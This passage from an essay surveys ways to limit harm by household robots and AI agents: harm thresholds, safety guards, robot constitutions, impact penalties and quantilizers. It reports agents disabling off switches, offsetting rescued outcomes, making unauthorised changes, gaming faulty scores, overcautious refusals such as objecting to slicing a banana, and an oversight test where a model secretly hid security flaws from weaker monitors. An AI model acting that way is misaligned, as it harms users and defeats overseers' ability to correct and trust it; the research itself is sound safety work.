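The line then moves as the agent gets better at predicting. That seems right up to a point, since we also expect more care from people who know more. But a robot that could foresee most of what the family will do would count much of it as its own doing. It might refuse to drive the grandfather to the shop because he will probably buy cigarettes. Ignorance would also become an excuse, so an agent that wanted more actions to be permitted would have a reason to avoid finding out what they would lead to.

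### How much harm is too much

Even with a definition of harm, the rule needs a limit. Liu, Ying and colleagues (2025), in *AGENTSAFE*, a test of robots' responses to dangerous instructions, call an instruction unsafe if the resulting plan contains at least one action a for which

harm(a, x) > τₓ.

Here x is any person or object in the room, or the robot itself. The function harm(a, x) estimates how badly action a would damage x, and τₓ is the maximum acceptable damage to x. A family can set a high limit for a sponge and a very low one for a person.

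This formula requires a damage estimate for every pair of an action and an object, and a limit for every object. The simulated rooms in *AGENTSAFE* contain an average of about 16 usable objects, so a room with one person and the robot would need about 18 limits. Liu and colleagues suggest that people can set these limits by hand from data. The formula also checks each action separately, so it can miss harm that comes only from a sequence, such as pouring acid and then bleach into the same sink.

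The researchers wrote dangerous instructions with the help of AI models, gave them to agents built on five models, and had GPT-4 judge the replies instead of calculating harm from the formula. Refusal rates for instructions to harm a person, such as poisoning a drink, ranged from 32% for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 90% for GLM-4V-9B. For instructions to damage the surroundings, they ranged from 2% to 28%, although that group includes setting fire to the curtains, which would also endanger anyone at home. None of the agents refused a harmless instruction. These models are now old, but the gap between 32% and 90% on the same instructions fairly illustrates how much a standard depends on the model applying it.

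The formula limits how bad a harm may be and leaves out how likely it is. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, limit the probability instead. Their guard keeps a set of theories about how the world works and updates the probability of each as evidence comes in. It does not average the theories' predictions, because an average can hide a serious danger. In one version of the method, it finds the theory τ with the largest value of

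P(τ | evidence) × P(harm | τ, action),

and blocks the action if that theory's own probability of harm is above the limit.

Suppose the robot is about to pour a clear liquid from an unlabelled bottle into a pan over a flame. It assigns a probability of 90% to water, 8% to vinegar and 2% to white spirit. The chance of a dangerous fire is 0.1% for water or vinegar and 60% for white spirit. The average chance of a fire is about 1.3%, which is within a limit of 5%. But white spirit has the largest product of probability and fire risk (0.02 × 0.6 = 0.012, against 0.0009 for water), so the guard uses the 60% fire risk for white spirit and blocks the action.

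Once the true theory has become the most probable one, the guard never underestimates the chance of harm. The theory the guard picks has at least as large a product as the true theory and no higher a probability, so that theory must predict at least as high a chance of harm. With enough independent evidence, the true theory does become the most probable, provided that it was in the set to begin with. A robot's experience of one kitchen is not independent evidence, because what happens one day depends on what the robot did the day before. For such cases, Bengio and colleagues prove weaker bounds, which depend on how probable the true theory seemed at the start.

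A guard like this will often block harmless actions, since a 2% probability of white spirit was enough to stop the robot. That is acceptable if the robot can then ask someone or read the other side of the bottle. It is not acceptable if the blocked action would have put out a fire, unless the guard applies the same pessimism to doing nothing. The method also doesn't define harm. It takes a safety specification as given and bounds the chance of breaking it, so every difficulty about preempted burns and golf clubs remains.

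### Constitutions for robots

Researchers who test whether AI models can judge physical harm mostly rely on people's judgments instead of these definitions. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025) introduces the ASIMOV benchmark, built partly from hospital injury reports and partly from ordinary photographs of homes and offices. One model suggested a dangerous change to a photograph, such as adding a chainsaw to a table, and another model made the change. The benchmark tests whether a model agrees with people about which instructions are undesirable in a given scene.

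They also generated "constitutions", lists of rules in plain English that a model reads before it judges. A model wrote rules to prevent each imagined accident, and a program merged them and dropped duplicates. Then the model looked for a situation in which a rule would give the wrong result, amended the rule to cover it, and repeated this. For example, Asimov's First Law, that a robot may not injure a human being, would stop a robot surgeon from operating, so the model changed it to allow for minimising harm.

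The best constitution reached an average agreement rate of 84.3% across two tests. In the normal test, the model scored 87.7% with the constitution and 83.6% without one, although without one it had to answer a vaguer question. In the other test, the instructions told the model to swap good and bad but still to follow its constitution strictly, and it scored 80.9%. With no constitution, the model scored 33.6% when told to swap good and bad. The constitution therefore added about four points in the normal test and about 47 in the other.

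This fits the difference between rules and standards. A short constitution built around the idea of a good person scored 88.8% in the normal test, the best of those listed, but 61.3% when the model's sense of good was reversed. A rule such as "do not exit the fenced area" doesn't depend on the model's sense of good, so it still works when that sense is reversed. But repeated amendment made the rules more general and much longer. The constitution that scored 84.3% has 128 entries and about 298,000 characters, the length of a short novel, so few families will read it before using the robot.

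When Sermanet and colleagues tried a constitution on live video, the model objected to slicing a banana because it was a fragile item, and to cutting an egg because it was a living thing. The banana objection is a plain error. The researchers count the egg objection as a moral judgement on which people disagree, and conclude that no constitution can be perfect because nobody can foresee every case or consequence.

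### Naming a danger and judging an action

A later version, ASIMOV-2.0, separately tests the skills needed to judge harm. *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025) presents 319 short scenarios based on real injury reports. In one, a three-year-old has a pill from his grandmother's pill case in his mouth. The model has to predict the likely injury and its severity, and then how a proposed action, such as telling the grandmother, would change the risk.

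GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 named the likely injury correctly 92.3% of the time on average. The best score for judging an action's effect was only 74%, compared with 38% for always answering that the action made no difference. The best score for judging how severe the injury would be after the action was 66%. A harm-based rule depends on these last two abilities, because it has to classify actions rather than scenes.

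The models also recognised risks less accurately in short generated videos than in text. GPT-5's accuracy was 40% lower, and Claude Opus 4.1's was 27% lower. Gemini 2.5 Pro's estimates of the last moment at which an injury could be prevented were off by 0.75 seconds on average. A robot moving at 1 metre per second travels 75 centimetres in that time.

Jindal and colleagues also gave models a robot's physical limits, such as a maximum load, and asked them to point to pictured objects that the robot could safely handle. The models pointed to a forbidden object in 38.6% to 75% of cases. This weakness may be fairly easy to repair, since a robotics model did better than all of them after training on just 200 examples.

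Even these scores probably overstate the models' ability. Five people labelled each scenario, and the researchers dropped the scenarios on which they disagreed too much. This is sensible because a benchmark needs right answers, but it removes much of Hart's penumbra, where a standard is hardest to apply.

In July 2026 Google released Gemini Robotics ER 2, which plans for robots and uses other models to move them. Hansen and Xu (2026), in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*, report that it outperforms its predecessor and other leading models at following safety constraints and detecting people. It stopped a humanoid robot when someone came near and restarted it only once the area was clear. When asked to find the moment of a key event in a video, such as when to stop pouring coffee, it was right 91.3% of the time, with an average error of 0.96 seconds. If coffee pours at 50 millilitres a second,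 an error of that size means about 48 millilitres too much or too little.

The release also came with a new test, ASIMOV-Agentic. It measures whether a planner refuses unsafe requests from the model that controls the robot's movements, can tell whether a task is possible, and asks for help when unsure (Parada, 2026, *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*). These tasks are closer to what a robot's judge has to do than answering a multiple-choice question about a pill.

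Even so, *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), Google DeepMind's official description of its model, tells users not to rely on the model for safety-critical work, including in any area where safety protocols are vital and a malfunction "could reasonably foreseeably lead to death ...". A kitchen with a gas stove is arguably such an area.

### Guards that check each action

An engineer can add a separate guard rather than rely on the planner's own judgement. *RoboSafe* (2025) describes a guard that turns a model's judgement into small pieces of code. Before each action, a model lists the visible objects and their properties, looks up similar past cases and writes a condition to check, such as that the robot is not holding a knife or fork. The code blocks the action if the condition is not met. A second part of the guard checks the order of events, for instance that the robot turns the stove off within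 a set number of steps after turning it on, and makes the robot change its plan if the robot has not done so.

In simulated homes, agents with no guard carried out 84% of hazardous instructions. With *RoboSafe*, they carried out 4.8%, and the share of harmless tasks they completed fell only from 96% to 89%. AgentSpec, a guard that uses hand-written rules, allowed 91% of the harmless tasks but also 66% of the hazardous instructions. ThinkSafe, which asks a model whether each action is dangerous, cut the share of hazardous instructions carried out to 7.6% but let the agents finish only 24% of the harmless tasks.

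However, many of the hazardous instructions were easy to spot. The danger is explicit in "Pour water on laptop while it is turned on", whereas in LatentHarm's tasks the instruction and the scene each seem harmless on their own. The guard was also much weaker on hazards that develop over several steps, where it raised the share of safe plans from 10% to 37%. The rest were still unsafe or incomplete.

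Lu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *HomeGuard*, focus on dangers that depend on the scene, such as heating food in a microwave when the bowl is metal. They think models miss these dangers because they look in the wrong place, not because they lack knowledge. Their guard first draws a box around the object the robot will handle, then boxes around anything nearby that could make the action dangerous, before giving a verdict. They trained it on edited photographs of real rooms, many in pairs that differ only in the hazard, such as a metal bowl and a ceramic one. They rewarded it for placing the boxes correctly as well as for reaching the right verdict.

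They tested several guards on 512 unsafe scenes and 272 safe ones:

| Guard | Unsafe scenes flagged | Right hazard named | Safe scenes wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| HomeGuard (larger version) | 91.0% | 74.9% | 13.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 87.5% | 61.0% | 25.2% |
| GPT-4o mini | 88.0% | 39.4% | 55.2% |
| ThinkSafe | 44.3% | 23.5% | 15.3% |

HomeGuard missed 9% of the unsafe scenes and flagged another 16% but identified the wrong hazard. Identifying the wrong hazard matters if the robot responds by moving the object it identified as dangerous. The boxes seem to help. When Lu and colleagues trained the smaller version without rewarding it for placing boxes, it flagged about as many unsafe scenes, but its false alarms rose from 22% to 42%.

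ThinkSafe stopped nearly everything in the *RoboSafe* tests, but in the tests by Lu and colleagues it missed more than half of the dangers and raised few false alarms. Part of the difference may be because false alarms add up over a task. A guard that wrongly blocks 15% of harmless steps will let only 27% of eight-step tasks finish (0.85⁸). But Lu and colleagues also ran ThinkSafe on a fairly small open model, and ThinkSafe's instructions set a standard that the model has to interpret, so its decisions depend on which model is used.

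Even a false-alarm rate of 13% is high for a home, because most household requests are harmless. Suppose 1 request in 100 is dangerous. Out of 10,000 requests, HomeGuard would catch 91 of the 100 dangerous ones and wrongly flag about 1,300 harmless ones, or about 14 false alarms for each real one. A family that has to answer every alarm will probably start approving requests without looking. HomeGuard's false-alarm rate rose to between 25% and 31% on two collections of scenes from other researchers.

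A photograph also goes out of date. *From bits to atoms* (2026), a survey of safety in physical AI, stresses that a single action can immediately change the risks in a room, so a safety judgment made before a robot opens an oven may be wrong afterwards. HomeGuard judges still pictures, and Lu and colleagues leave people in motion to future work.

Recent tests of whole robots in simulation suggest that finishing a task is poor evidence that the robot did it without causing harm. According to *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026), control models that succeeded at more than 90% of tabletop tasks were unsafe in 18–28% of runs, and 38–56% of successful runs in a simulated kitchen broke at least one safety condition. *ForesightSafety-VLA* (2026), which covers 13 kinds of hazard, also finds that unsafe successes are common. *SafeRelBench* (2026) links many such failures to how objects are placed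 relative to one another. The seven agents it tested could often name a plausible next step but had trouble recognizing that something else had to be moved first.

A judge also needs the right facts. *When the World Is the Test Suite* describes agents that reliably approved valid actions when researchers gave them all the evidence, but succeeded far less often on the same cases when they had to gather the evidence and act themselves. A model that can state the rule against putting a metal bowl in a microwave may still fail to open the door and check for one.

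## Penalising side effects that nobody listed

A harm-based rule needs a judge who can recognise harm. Researchers developed impact measures to avoid needing one. An impact measure scores how much an agent has changed the world, and the agent loses reward in proportion to that score. Researchers hope that if the agent changes little beyond its task, nobody will need to list what matters.

The usual example is a robot that has to cross a room as fast as possible with a vase in its path. Its reward doesn't mention the vase, so it walks into it and breaks it. The designer could add a penalty for breaking vases, then another for lamps, and would still forget something. A penalty for changing anything in the room covers all of these objects, including the ones the designer forgot.

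People have already arranged their surroundings to suit themselves, so a large change to a room is more likely to spoil something than to improve it. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021) give this in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* as a reason to expect a penalty on large changes to work, even when nobody has listed the side effects to avoid.

Some tasks do require permanent changes. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, contrast the vase with an omelette, which nobody can make without breaking eggs. A ban on irreversible changes would forbid the omelette however much the family wanted it, so they subtract a penalty instead:

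total reward = r − β · d(s, s′)

Here r is the reward for the task, s is the current state and s′ is the baseline state. The deviation d measures how far s is from s′, and β sets the weight of the penalty. The penalty for breaking the vase outweighs the second or two the robot would save, but the robot will still break the eggs because the whole reward for the omelette depends on it. Turner's whitelisting also used a penalty, but it needed a list of acceptable changes.

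### Measuring lost options

The simplest deviation measure checks whether the robot can return to the baseline state. It gives the same penalty for any irreversible change, whether the robot breaks one vase or a hundred. A robot that has already broken eggs for an omelette therefore has no further reason to avoid breaking a vase.

Krakovna and colleagues' alternative, relative reachability, is the average loss in the robot's ability to reach other states:

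d(s, s′) = (1/|S|) · Σ max[R(s′, x) − R(s, x), 0]

The sum runs over every state x in the set of states S, and |S| is the number of states. In the simplest version, R(s, x) is 1 if the robot can ever get from s to x and 0 if it can't. Another version gives a lower value to states that take longer to reach.

Suppose a room has two rows of three squares. The robot starts at the top left, its charger is at the top right, and the vase stands between them. The robot moves one square at a time, not diagonally, and breaks the vase if it enters the vase's square. While the vase is intact, the robot can be in any of the other five squares. Once the vase is broken, it can be in any of the six. That makes 11 states, all of which the robot can reach from the start. After it breaks the vase it can reach only six, so

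d = (11 − 6)/11 = 5/11, or about 0.45.

Walking round the vase scores 0, because the robot can still reach everything. The direct route takes two steps and the detour takes four. If the robot loses 1 point per step and the penalty applies once, it takes the detour whenever β × 5/11 is more than 2. Any β above 4.4 therefore makes it avoid the vase, even though nobody listed vases as something to protect.

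Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, measure lost options by goals instead of states. They give the agent a set of auxiliary goals, which are things it might have had to do instead of its task. Q_i(s, a) is the most reward it could still earn on goal i after taking action a in state s, and ∅ is the action of doing nothing. The agent then maximises

R(s, a) − λ · Σ |Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, ∅)| / Σ Q_i(s, ∅),

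where R is the task reward and λ is the penalty weight. They call this attainable utility preservation, or AUP.

Suppose the robot in the same room has two auxiliary goals, putting flowers in the vase and reaching the right-hand wall. If it waits, it could still earn 10 points for the flowers and 8 for the wall. If it walks into the vase, it could earn 0 for the flowers and 9 for the wall, which is now closer. The penalty before weighting is (10 + 1)/18, or 0.61. A step down towards the detour takes the robot one step further from the vase but no further from the wall. The flower score drops by one point and the wall score stays the same, so the penalty is 1/18, or 0.06.

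The robot is penalised for getting closer to the wall because Turner and colleagues count gains in ability as well as losses. They count gains to discourage the agent from disabling its off switch. If doing nothing would lead to shutdown, disabling the switch increases what the agent can achieve on almost every goal, and a penalty for losses alone would allow this. *Low impact agency* (2023), a later review, similarly notes that an agent that keeps its abilities steady has no incentive to gather power or improve itself.

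### What to compare the robot with

The deviation also depends on the baseline, and each of the three common choices goes wrong in its own way.

The obvious baseline for measuring side effects is the starting state. Krakovna and colleagues tested it in a simulated sushi restaurant, where a conveyor belt carries a dish to a hungry customer. Nobody can restore the starting state once the customer has eaten the sushi, so an agent using relative reachability or attainable utility took the dish off the belt. Researchers call such an agent clingy because it stops other people from changing things, as a kitchen robot would if it cooked dinner and then kept the family from eating it.

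The inaction baseline is the state the world would be in if the agent had done nothing since the start. The customer eats the sushi in that world too, so the agent has no reason to interfere. But suppose the agent's task is to rescue a vase on the belt before it falls off the end. If the agent had done nothing, the vase would have broken, so an intact vase counts as a deviation at every later step. The agent therefore rescues the vase, collects its reward, then puts the vase back on the belt so that it breaks. This is called offsetting. A kitchen robot with the same fault would take a smoking pan off the burner and then put it back.

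Under the stepwise inaction baseline, the agent compares each action only with doing nothing at that moment. Once the vase is off the belt, doing nothing leaves it intact, so the agent leaves it alone. However, this comparison misses delayed effects. If the agent drops a vase from a tall building, the vase is still whole one step later, and by the time it lands, it would break even if the agent did nothing. The usual fix is to simulate what would happen if the agent took the action and then did nothing, and compare that with what would happen if it did nothing from the start.

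*Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) describes a case that this fix still gets wrong. A robot opens the front door to go shopping, and the wind will blow over a vase unless the robot closes the door. The simulation penalises the robot for the vase as soon as it opens the door. After that, the broken vase is the default outcome, so the robot gains nothing by closing the door. The inaction baseline would give it a reason to close the door, but would also bring back the incentive to smash the rescued vase.

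None of the baselines deals well with people who react to the robot, such as the guests who stay late after a good dinner. If the robot is penalised for what they break, it has a reason to send them home. If it is never penalised for the results of people's choices, it can avoid a penalty by getting a guest to do the damage.

### Gridworlds and SafeLife

Turner and colleagues compared several designs in five small grid worlds. The agent had to avoid getting a crate permanently stuck in a corner, bumping into a person, disabling its off switch, putting a rescued vase back on the belt, and blocking a pallet on its way to someone.

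| Design | Crate | Person | Off switch | Rescued vase | Pallet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | fail | fail | fail | pass | pass |
| Relative reachability, inaction baseline | pass | pass | fail | fail | pass |
| AUP, starting state | pass | pass | fail | pass | fail |
| AUP, inaction baseline | pass | pass | pass | fail | pass |
| AUP, stepwise, losses only | pass | pass | fail | pass | pass |
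| AUP, stepwise, gains and losses | pass | pass | pass | pass | pass |

The failures mostly result from the choice of baseline and whether the penalty counts gains as well as losses. Turner and colleagues expected relative reachability to pass all five tests too if it used the same choices as the last row. More surprisingly, five random auxiliary goals were enough, though none involved crates or vases. The paper's explanation is that damage tends to interfere with many goals at once, so an agent that protects a few arbitrary goals also protects the ones people care about.

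These worlds had only dozens of states. In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) used SafeLife, a game with billions of states. It is based on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells live or die depending on their neighbours. Patterns can collapse when the agent just walks past. The agent earns reward for creating or removing certain cells. Its side-effect score is the difference between the green cells at the end and those that would have been there without the agent.

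The AUP agent had one auxiliary goal, which a small neural network produced from the agent's random exploration. Across four tasks, it caused 28%, about 75%, 63% and 39% as much disturbance as an agent trained with no penalty. It earned at least as much reward as that agent on three of the tasks and less on the other. An agent trained with a cruder penalty, for every cell that differed from its starting state, caused less disturbance than the AUP agent on two tasks where little changed by itself. It usually earned no reward on the task where new cells kept appearing at random.

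This is good evidence that the idea works beyond toy problems, but the researchers tested the agents mainly in the levels where they had trained, and AUP doesn't prevent damage during training. The agent's behaviour also depended heavily on the penalty weight, λ. A moderate increase made the agent more cautious, and larger increases made it stop moving.

In the door-and-vase paper, Krakovna and colleagues tried rewarding the agent for being able to complete possible future tasks. For each task, they imagine a second agent that has done nothing so far, and the real agent earns the reward only when both have reached the goal. The real agent gains nothing by keeping sushi from a customer, because the idle agent could not have reached a goal involving that sushi. They proved that this removes the incentive to interfere when each action's outcome is certain. In puzzles with two boxes, an ordinary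 agent caused two side effects per episode and theirs caused none. With three boxes, the exact method ran out of memory, and an approximation caused about one side effect per episode, compared with three for the ordinary agent.

Much recent work on side effects concerns AI agents that use software, where it is often possible to list the permitted changes. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) observes that researchers have mostly tested language-model agents for side effects rather than training them to avoid them. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) gave 11 models 201 office tasks and specified which changes to emails, calendars and support tickets the user had authorised. The models made an unauthorised change in 15.2% of runs, and in 12.8% of the runs that met the user's goal. The test needs no impact measure, because a program can record every change the agent makes. The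 test counts an email to the wrong person as a violation even if it causes no harm.

### Keeping options open for a later instruction

These penalties worked in tests for several years before anyone stated exactly what problem they solved. Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli (2022), in *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization*, propose treating the agent as acting before it knows its real objective. A person will reveal the objective later, and until then the agent should do what it can while staying able to pursue whatever that objective is.

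Suppose there is a fixed chance p at each step that the agent learns the objective. They prove that until then it should maximise

R′(s) = (1 − p) · E[R(s)] + p · E[V_R(s)],

with later steps counting for less. Both averages run over the objectives the person might reveal. R(s) is the immediate reward under one of them, and V_R(s) is the most the agent could earn from state s onwards if that objective turned out to be the real one.

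For example, let p be 0.1. Walking through the vase gains the robot 0.2 points now, but half the instructions it might later receive need the vase, and each of those is worth 10 points. The shortcut gains 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 points and loses 0.1 × 5 = 0.5, so the robot should go around the vase. Lost options have a weight of p/(1 − p) relative to immediate reward, which gives the penalty weight a meaning it lacked before. A robot that expects to learn sooner what people want should protect its options more.

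They tested this account by letting agents act for ten steps before revealing one of 1,000 random objectives. In the crate world, the AUP agent did better than an agent with no penalty on 78% of the objectives. In the world with a person in the way, it did better on only 49%, though its average score was slightly higher. They could not explain the difference. They also called the choice of baseline "more of an art than a science" and had not derived AUP from their theory.

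The options in this account are the agent's own. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) criticises both AUP and the future-task method for this, and instead begins with a constraint on harm to the people affected, within which the agent pursues its own objective. If a tall robot in a kitchen puts every mug on the top shelf, it can still reach them all and so loses almost no options, but the grandfather can no longer make himself tea. One could measure his options instead, but the robot would then need a model of what he can do and might want to do.

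### Setting the weight from experience

Choosing the penalty weight by hand is risky, because a low weight permits damage and a high one stops the robot from working. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, let the weight change as the agent acts. They keep AUP's comparison with a cautious baseline action a₀, but replace the auxiliary goals with scores q_i from a group of overseers, such as smaller AI models. The agent picks the action with the highest value of

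U(s, a) − λ · Σ |q_i(s, a) − q_i(s, a₀)|,

where U is how much the agent itself favours the action. After each action, someone or something reports a loss ℓ, which in the simplest case is 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise. The weight then changes to

λ + η(ℓ − α),

where α is the violation rate the user will accept and η is the step size. With α = 5% and η = 0.3, a violation raises λ by 0.285 and a safe action lowers it by 0.015. It therefore takes 19 safe actions to cancel the effect of one violation, which is how the rate settles near one in 20.

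They prove that the average loss over n actions is at most

α + [(λ_safe − λ₀)/η + 1]/n,

where λ₀ is the starting weight and λ_safe is a weight at which the agent always chooses the baseline action. The proof is short. Above λ_safe the agent causes no losses, so λ can never climb more than one step past it, and this limits how many violations can occur before safe actions bring the weight down again. If λ_safe is 3 and λ₀ is 0, the agent can commit at most 11 violations beyond the accepted 5%, however long it runs.

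The guarantee doesn't require the situations to resemble one another, or the overseers to be any good. Poor overseers make the agent less useful, because it needs a larger weight to rule out bad actions and so gives up more good ones. But the proof does require that:

- the baseline action is always available and never causes a loss;
- the agent learns the loss after each action, although limited delay or random error only weakens the bound;
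- every other action has a penalty above zero, and there are finitely many states and actions.

Overman and Bayati tested the method on 300 real software problems. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote a minimal, a medium and a thorough solution to each. About half the time, it had secret instructions to hide a security flaw in the thorough one. Ten overseers running on a weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, scored each solution after seeing four random files from the project.

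| Rule for choosing | Flawed solutions chosen | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Always the minimal solution | 0% | 12.0% |
| Accept 5% violations | 5.0% | 14.3% |
| Accept 10% violations | 9.7% | 15.3% |
| Accept 25% violations | 21.0% | 19.7% |
| No penalty | 55.0% | 29.0% |

The violation rates are close to their targets, but at a target of 5% the agent solved only 2.3 percentage points more problems than if it had always played safe. The tradeoff was better in a text adventure with moral choices, where a target of 15% reduced violations from 21.5% to 12.7% and the agent scored about as well as with no penalty. With a target of 5%, the violation rate was 6.2% over 100 moves, an excess the bound allows in such a short run.

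For a kitchen robot, the assumptions are harder to meet than in software. A robot holding a pan of boiling water may have no baseline action that is certain to be harmless. It may not find out for days that it left the freezer open. Most importantly, the method becomes cautious only after violations, and a house fire counts as one violation. Overman and Bayati acknowledge that a limit on the long-run rate is poorly suited to rare catastrophes, and suggest separate monitoring for those. The method seems better suited to scuffed floors and chipped plates, which are frequent, visible and cheap to repair or replace.

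### How values come back in

Lindner and colleagues argue that an impact measure doesn't remove the need to say what matters, because each part of it depends on someone's judgement. For instance, doing nothing is a reasonable baseline for a robot vacuum cleaner but not for a car on a motorway, where it ends in a crash. Krakovna and colleagues had noticed in 2018 that if the baseline is always a crash, a driving agent isn't penalised for spilling coffee over the seats.

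They later replied that a baseline represents what happens by default, not what is safe, and that a bad default outcome is not the agent's side effect. That is fair for a robot standing idle while someone else's pan burns. It is less convincing once the robot is driving a car, because people are relying on it to steer. Following the road would be a better baseline, but specifying it requires knowledge of driving.

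The choice of variables raises a similar problem. In a chaotic system such as the weather, any movement eventually changes almost everything, so an agent that predicted well enough would find that every action had a huge impact. It would either do nothing or have a penalty too weak to prevent real damage. A coarser description of the world could avoid this, but choosing what to leave out means deciding what doesn't matter. If the description includes the papers on a desk but not their order, a robot can shuffle a manuscript without penalty. Lindner and colleagues prefer to compare probabilities instead of single futures, since moving an arm barely changes the chance of a storm. This solves the problem with the weather, but the robot can still shuffle the manuscript without penalty if the description omits the order of the papers.

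Even with good variables, the size of a change may not match the harm it does. Lindner and colleagues imagine an AI that runs a chemical plant and is penalised for each kilogram of waste. If one process releases 10 kg of oxygen and another releases 1 kg of poison, the AI chooses the poison. Changing the penalty's weight doesn't correct this, because the measure ranks the two processes in the wrong order. AUP could rank them correctly with auxiliary goals that depend on clean air, but then somebody has to choose goals that reflect what people value. The success of random goals in gridworlds is only a partial answer. Breaking things there closed off many states, and there is no particular reason to expect a random goal to favour oxygen over poison.

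Some tasks also require a large change. Schimpf and Fluri, in *Open Problems in Negative Side Effect Minimization*, object that the leading methods cannot distinguish good high-impact actions from bad ones. Suppose the robot could put out a kitchen fire that would otherwise burn down the house. Doing so has an enormous impact compared with doing nothing. Relative reachability would not penalise the rescue because it counts only losses, but for the same reason it let an agent disable its off switch. AUP also counts gains, which protects the off switch but penalises saving the house. A large enough reward for putting out fires would outweigh the penalty, but someone would have to think of fires in advance.

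Schimpf and Fluri add that these methods need a learning period before they work. The robot must learn how its actions affect its options, either in a simulation, which will differ from the house, or in the house itself, where the robot is not yet safe.

The most practical reply is to use the measure to decide when the AI should ask a person. Lindner and colleagues suggest treating a high penalty as a sign that the agent needs feedback, and Schimpf and Fluri, in the discussion of their post, consider having people sign off on high-impact actions. The measure then only has to pick out unusual plans, and a person judges whether they are good. As Schimpf and Fluri point out, the person must still understand the plan and what would happen without it. That is easy enough when the robot plans to move a bookcase, but if a pan is on fire there may be no time to ask.

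## Limiting an agent to what a trusted person would do

"Human-compatible options" could be taken literally, as the options that a competent and well-meaning person might choose in the robot's place. People clear kitchen tables every day and rarely flood a power strip. They avoid many kinds of damage that nobody warned them about, so their behaviour reflects much of the knowledge that other definitions need someone to write down. Under this definition, nobody has to define harm or choose a baseline, but the robot needs a model of how such people behave.

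A robot that only copied people would be about as safe as they are, but no more useful. Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a compromise called a quantilizer, which MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises. A quantilizer ranks the actions a person might take by usefulness, keeps the best fraction q, and picks one of those at random.

### The best hundredth of what people do

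If a person might clear the table in 10,000 equally likely ways, one of which floods the power strip, a robot with q = 0.01 picks at random from the 100 most useful. At worst, the dangerous way is among them, perhaps because dousing the candle with the pan is quick, and the robot floods the strip 1 time in 100. A robot that always chose the most useful way would flood it every time if the dangerous way ranked first.

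More generally, let γ(a) be the probability that a person takes action a. Keeping a fraction q of this probability and scaling it back up to 1 multiplies whatever remains by 1/q, so the robot takes action a with probability P(a) ≤ γ(a)/q. If c(a) is the harm from action a, and is never negative, then

Σ P(a) · c(a) ≤ (1/q) · Σ γ(a) · c(a).

The robot's expected harm is at most 1/q times a person's. If q is 0.01, a human accident rate of 1 in 10,000 becomes at most 1 in 100. This bound holds for every possible measure of harm c, so it covers vases, manuscripts and anything else that nobody listed. Taylor also proved that no other method with this guarantee is more useful on average. Under the guarantee, no action can be more than 1/q times as likely as it is for a person, and a quantilizer makes the best actions exactly 1/q times as likely.

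The added risk is considerable. Clearing one table a day, a person has an accident about every 27 years, while the robot could have one every 100 days.

A milder choice of q can be both safer and more useful. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example of an AI model with three possible outputs and a faulty score. The model produces the first two 49% of the time each and the third 2% of the time. Their chances of being acceptable are 90%, 60% and 40%, but the third gets the highest score and the second the lowest. Applying quantilizers to these numbers gives:

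| Rule | Chance of an acceptable output |
|---|---|
| Copy the model (q = 1) | 74% |
| q = 0.5 | 88% |
| q = 0.1 | 80% |
| q = 0.02 | 40% |

At q = 0.02, the third output becomes 50 times as likely, the most the bound allows. But finding the best q requires knowing which outputs are acceptable, and the score was supposed to substitute for that knowledge.

The simplest way to approximate a quantilizer is to draw N options from the model of people and take the highest-scoring one. No option can become more than N times as likely, so drawing 100 gives the same bound as q = 0.01. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) adds pessimism to this method to reduce the exploitation of faulty scores, and analyses a case where quality is normally distributed. Even with a perfect score, the best of N options is on average at most √(2 ln N) standard deviations better than a typical one. Going from 100 options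 to 10,000 raises this maximum average gain from 3.0 to 4.3 standard deviations, but raises the limit on harm a hundredfold.

The guarantee also covers only harms, so it is weak where ordinary actions do a lot of harm and even more good. Suppose a surgeon's operations save 20 patients in 100 and kill one. A quantilizer that ranked operations by speed could multiply the deaths by 1/q, and the bound doesn't guarantee that it would still save the other 20.

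In *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, Carey (2019) tested the idea in three computer games with faulty scores. In one, a simulated hopping robot was meant to travel but earned points for leaning forward, so an agent trained to maximise the points leaned over and fell. Quantilizers, which learned from recordings of people playing, did better than the maximising agents in all three games. However, only the quantilizer with q = 0.01 in the hopping game did much better than plain imitation, and in the other two games quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation. The agents had only a sample of human play to learn from and copied it imperfectly, as any household robot would.

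### Single steps and whole plans

The bound applies to a single choice, but cooking dinner involves many. Suppose a person makes each of three mistakes independently, 1 time in 100: leaving a burner on, dropping a tea towel beside it, and walking out of the kitchen. All three happen together once in a million dinners and start a fire. If the robot quantilizes each step separately with q = 0.1, each mistake can happen up to 1 time in 10, so there could be a fire once in 1,000 dinners. Over n steps, a combination of actions can become (1/q)ⁿ times as likely. For ten steps that factor is ten billion, which is too large for the bound to offer any protection.

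If the robot instead samples whole plans for the dinner and keeps the best tenth, the fire can happen at most once in 100,000 dinners. Sampling whole plans rather than single steps matters only when harm comes from a combination of steps. If each step does its own separate damage, such as a scratch on the worktop, the total damage rises at most tenfold with either method.

Drawing whole plans instead of choosing step by step makes the robot less useful, because the best tenth of whole dinners are only what a decent cook manages on a good evening. Keeping the best tenth at each of ten steps selects something like one dinner in ten billion. A plan must also cover what the robot does if a child walks in, so it is a policy, which is how Carey treats it. A model of people's policies is much harder to learn than a model of their next movement.

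### When the model of people is unsure
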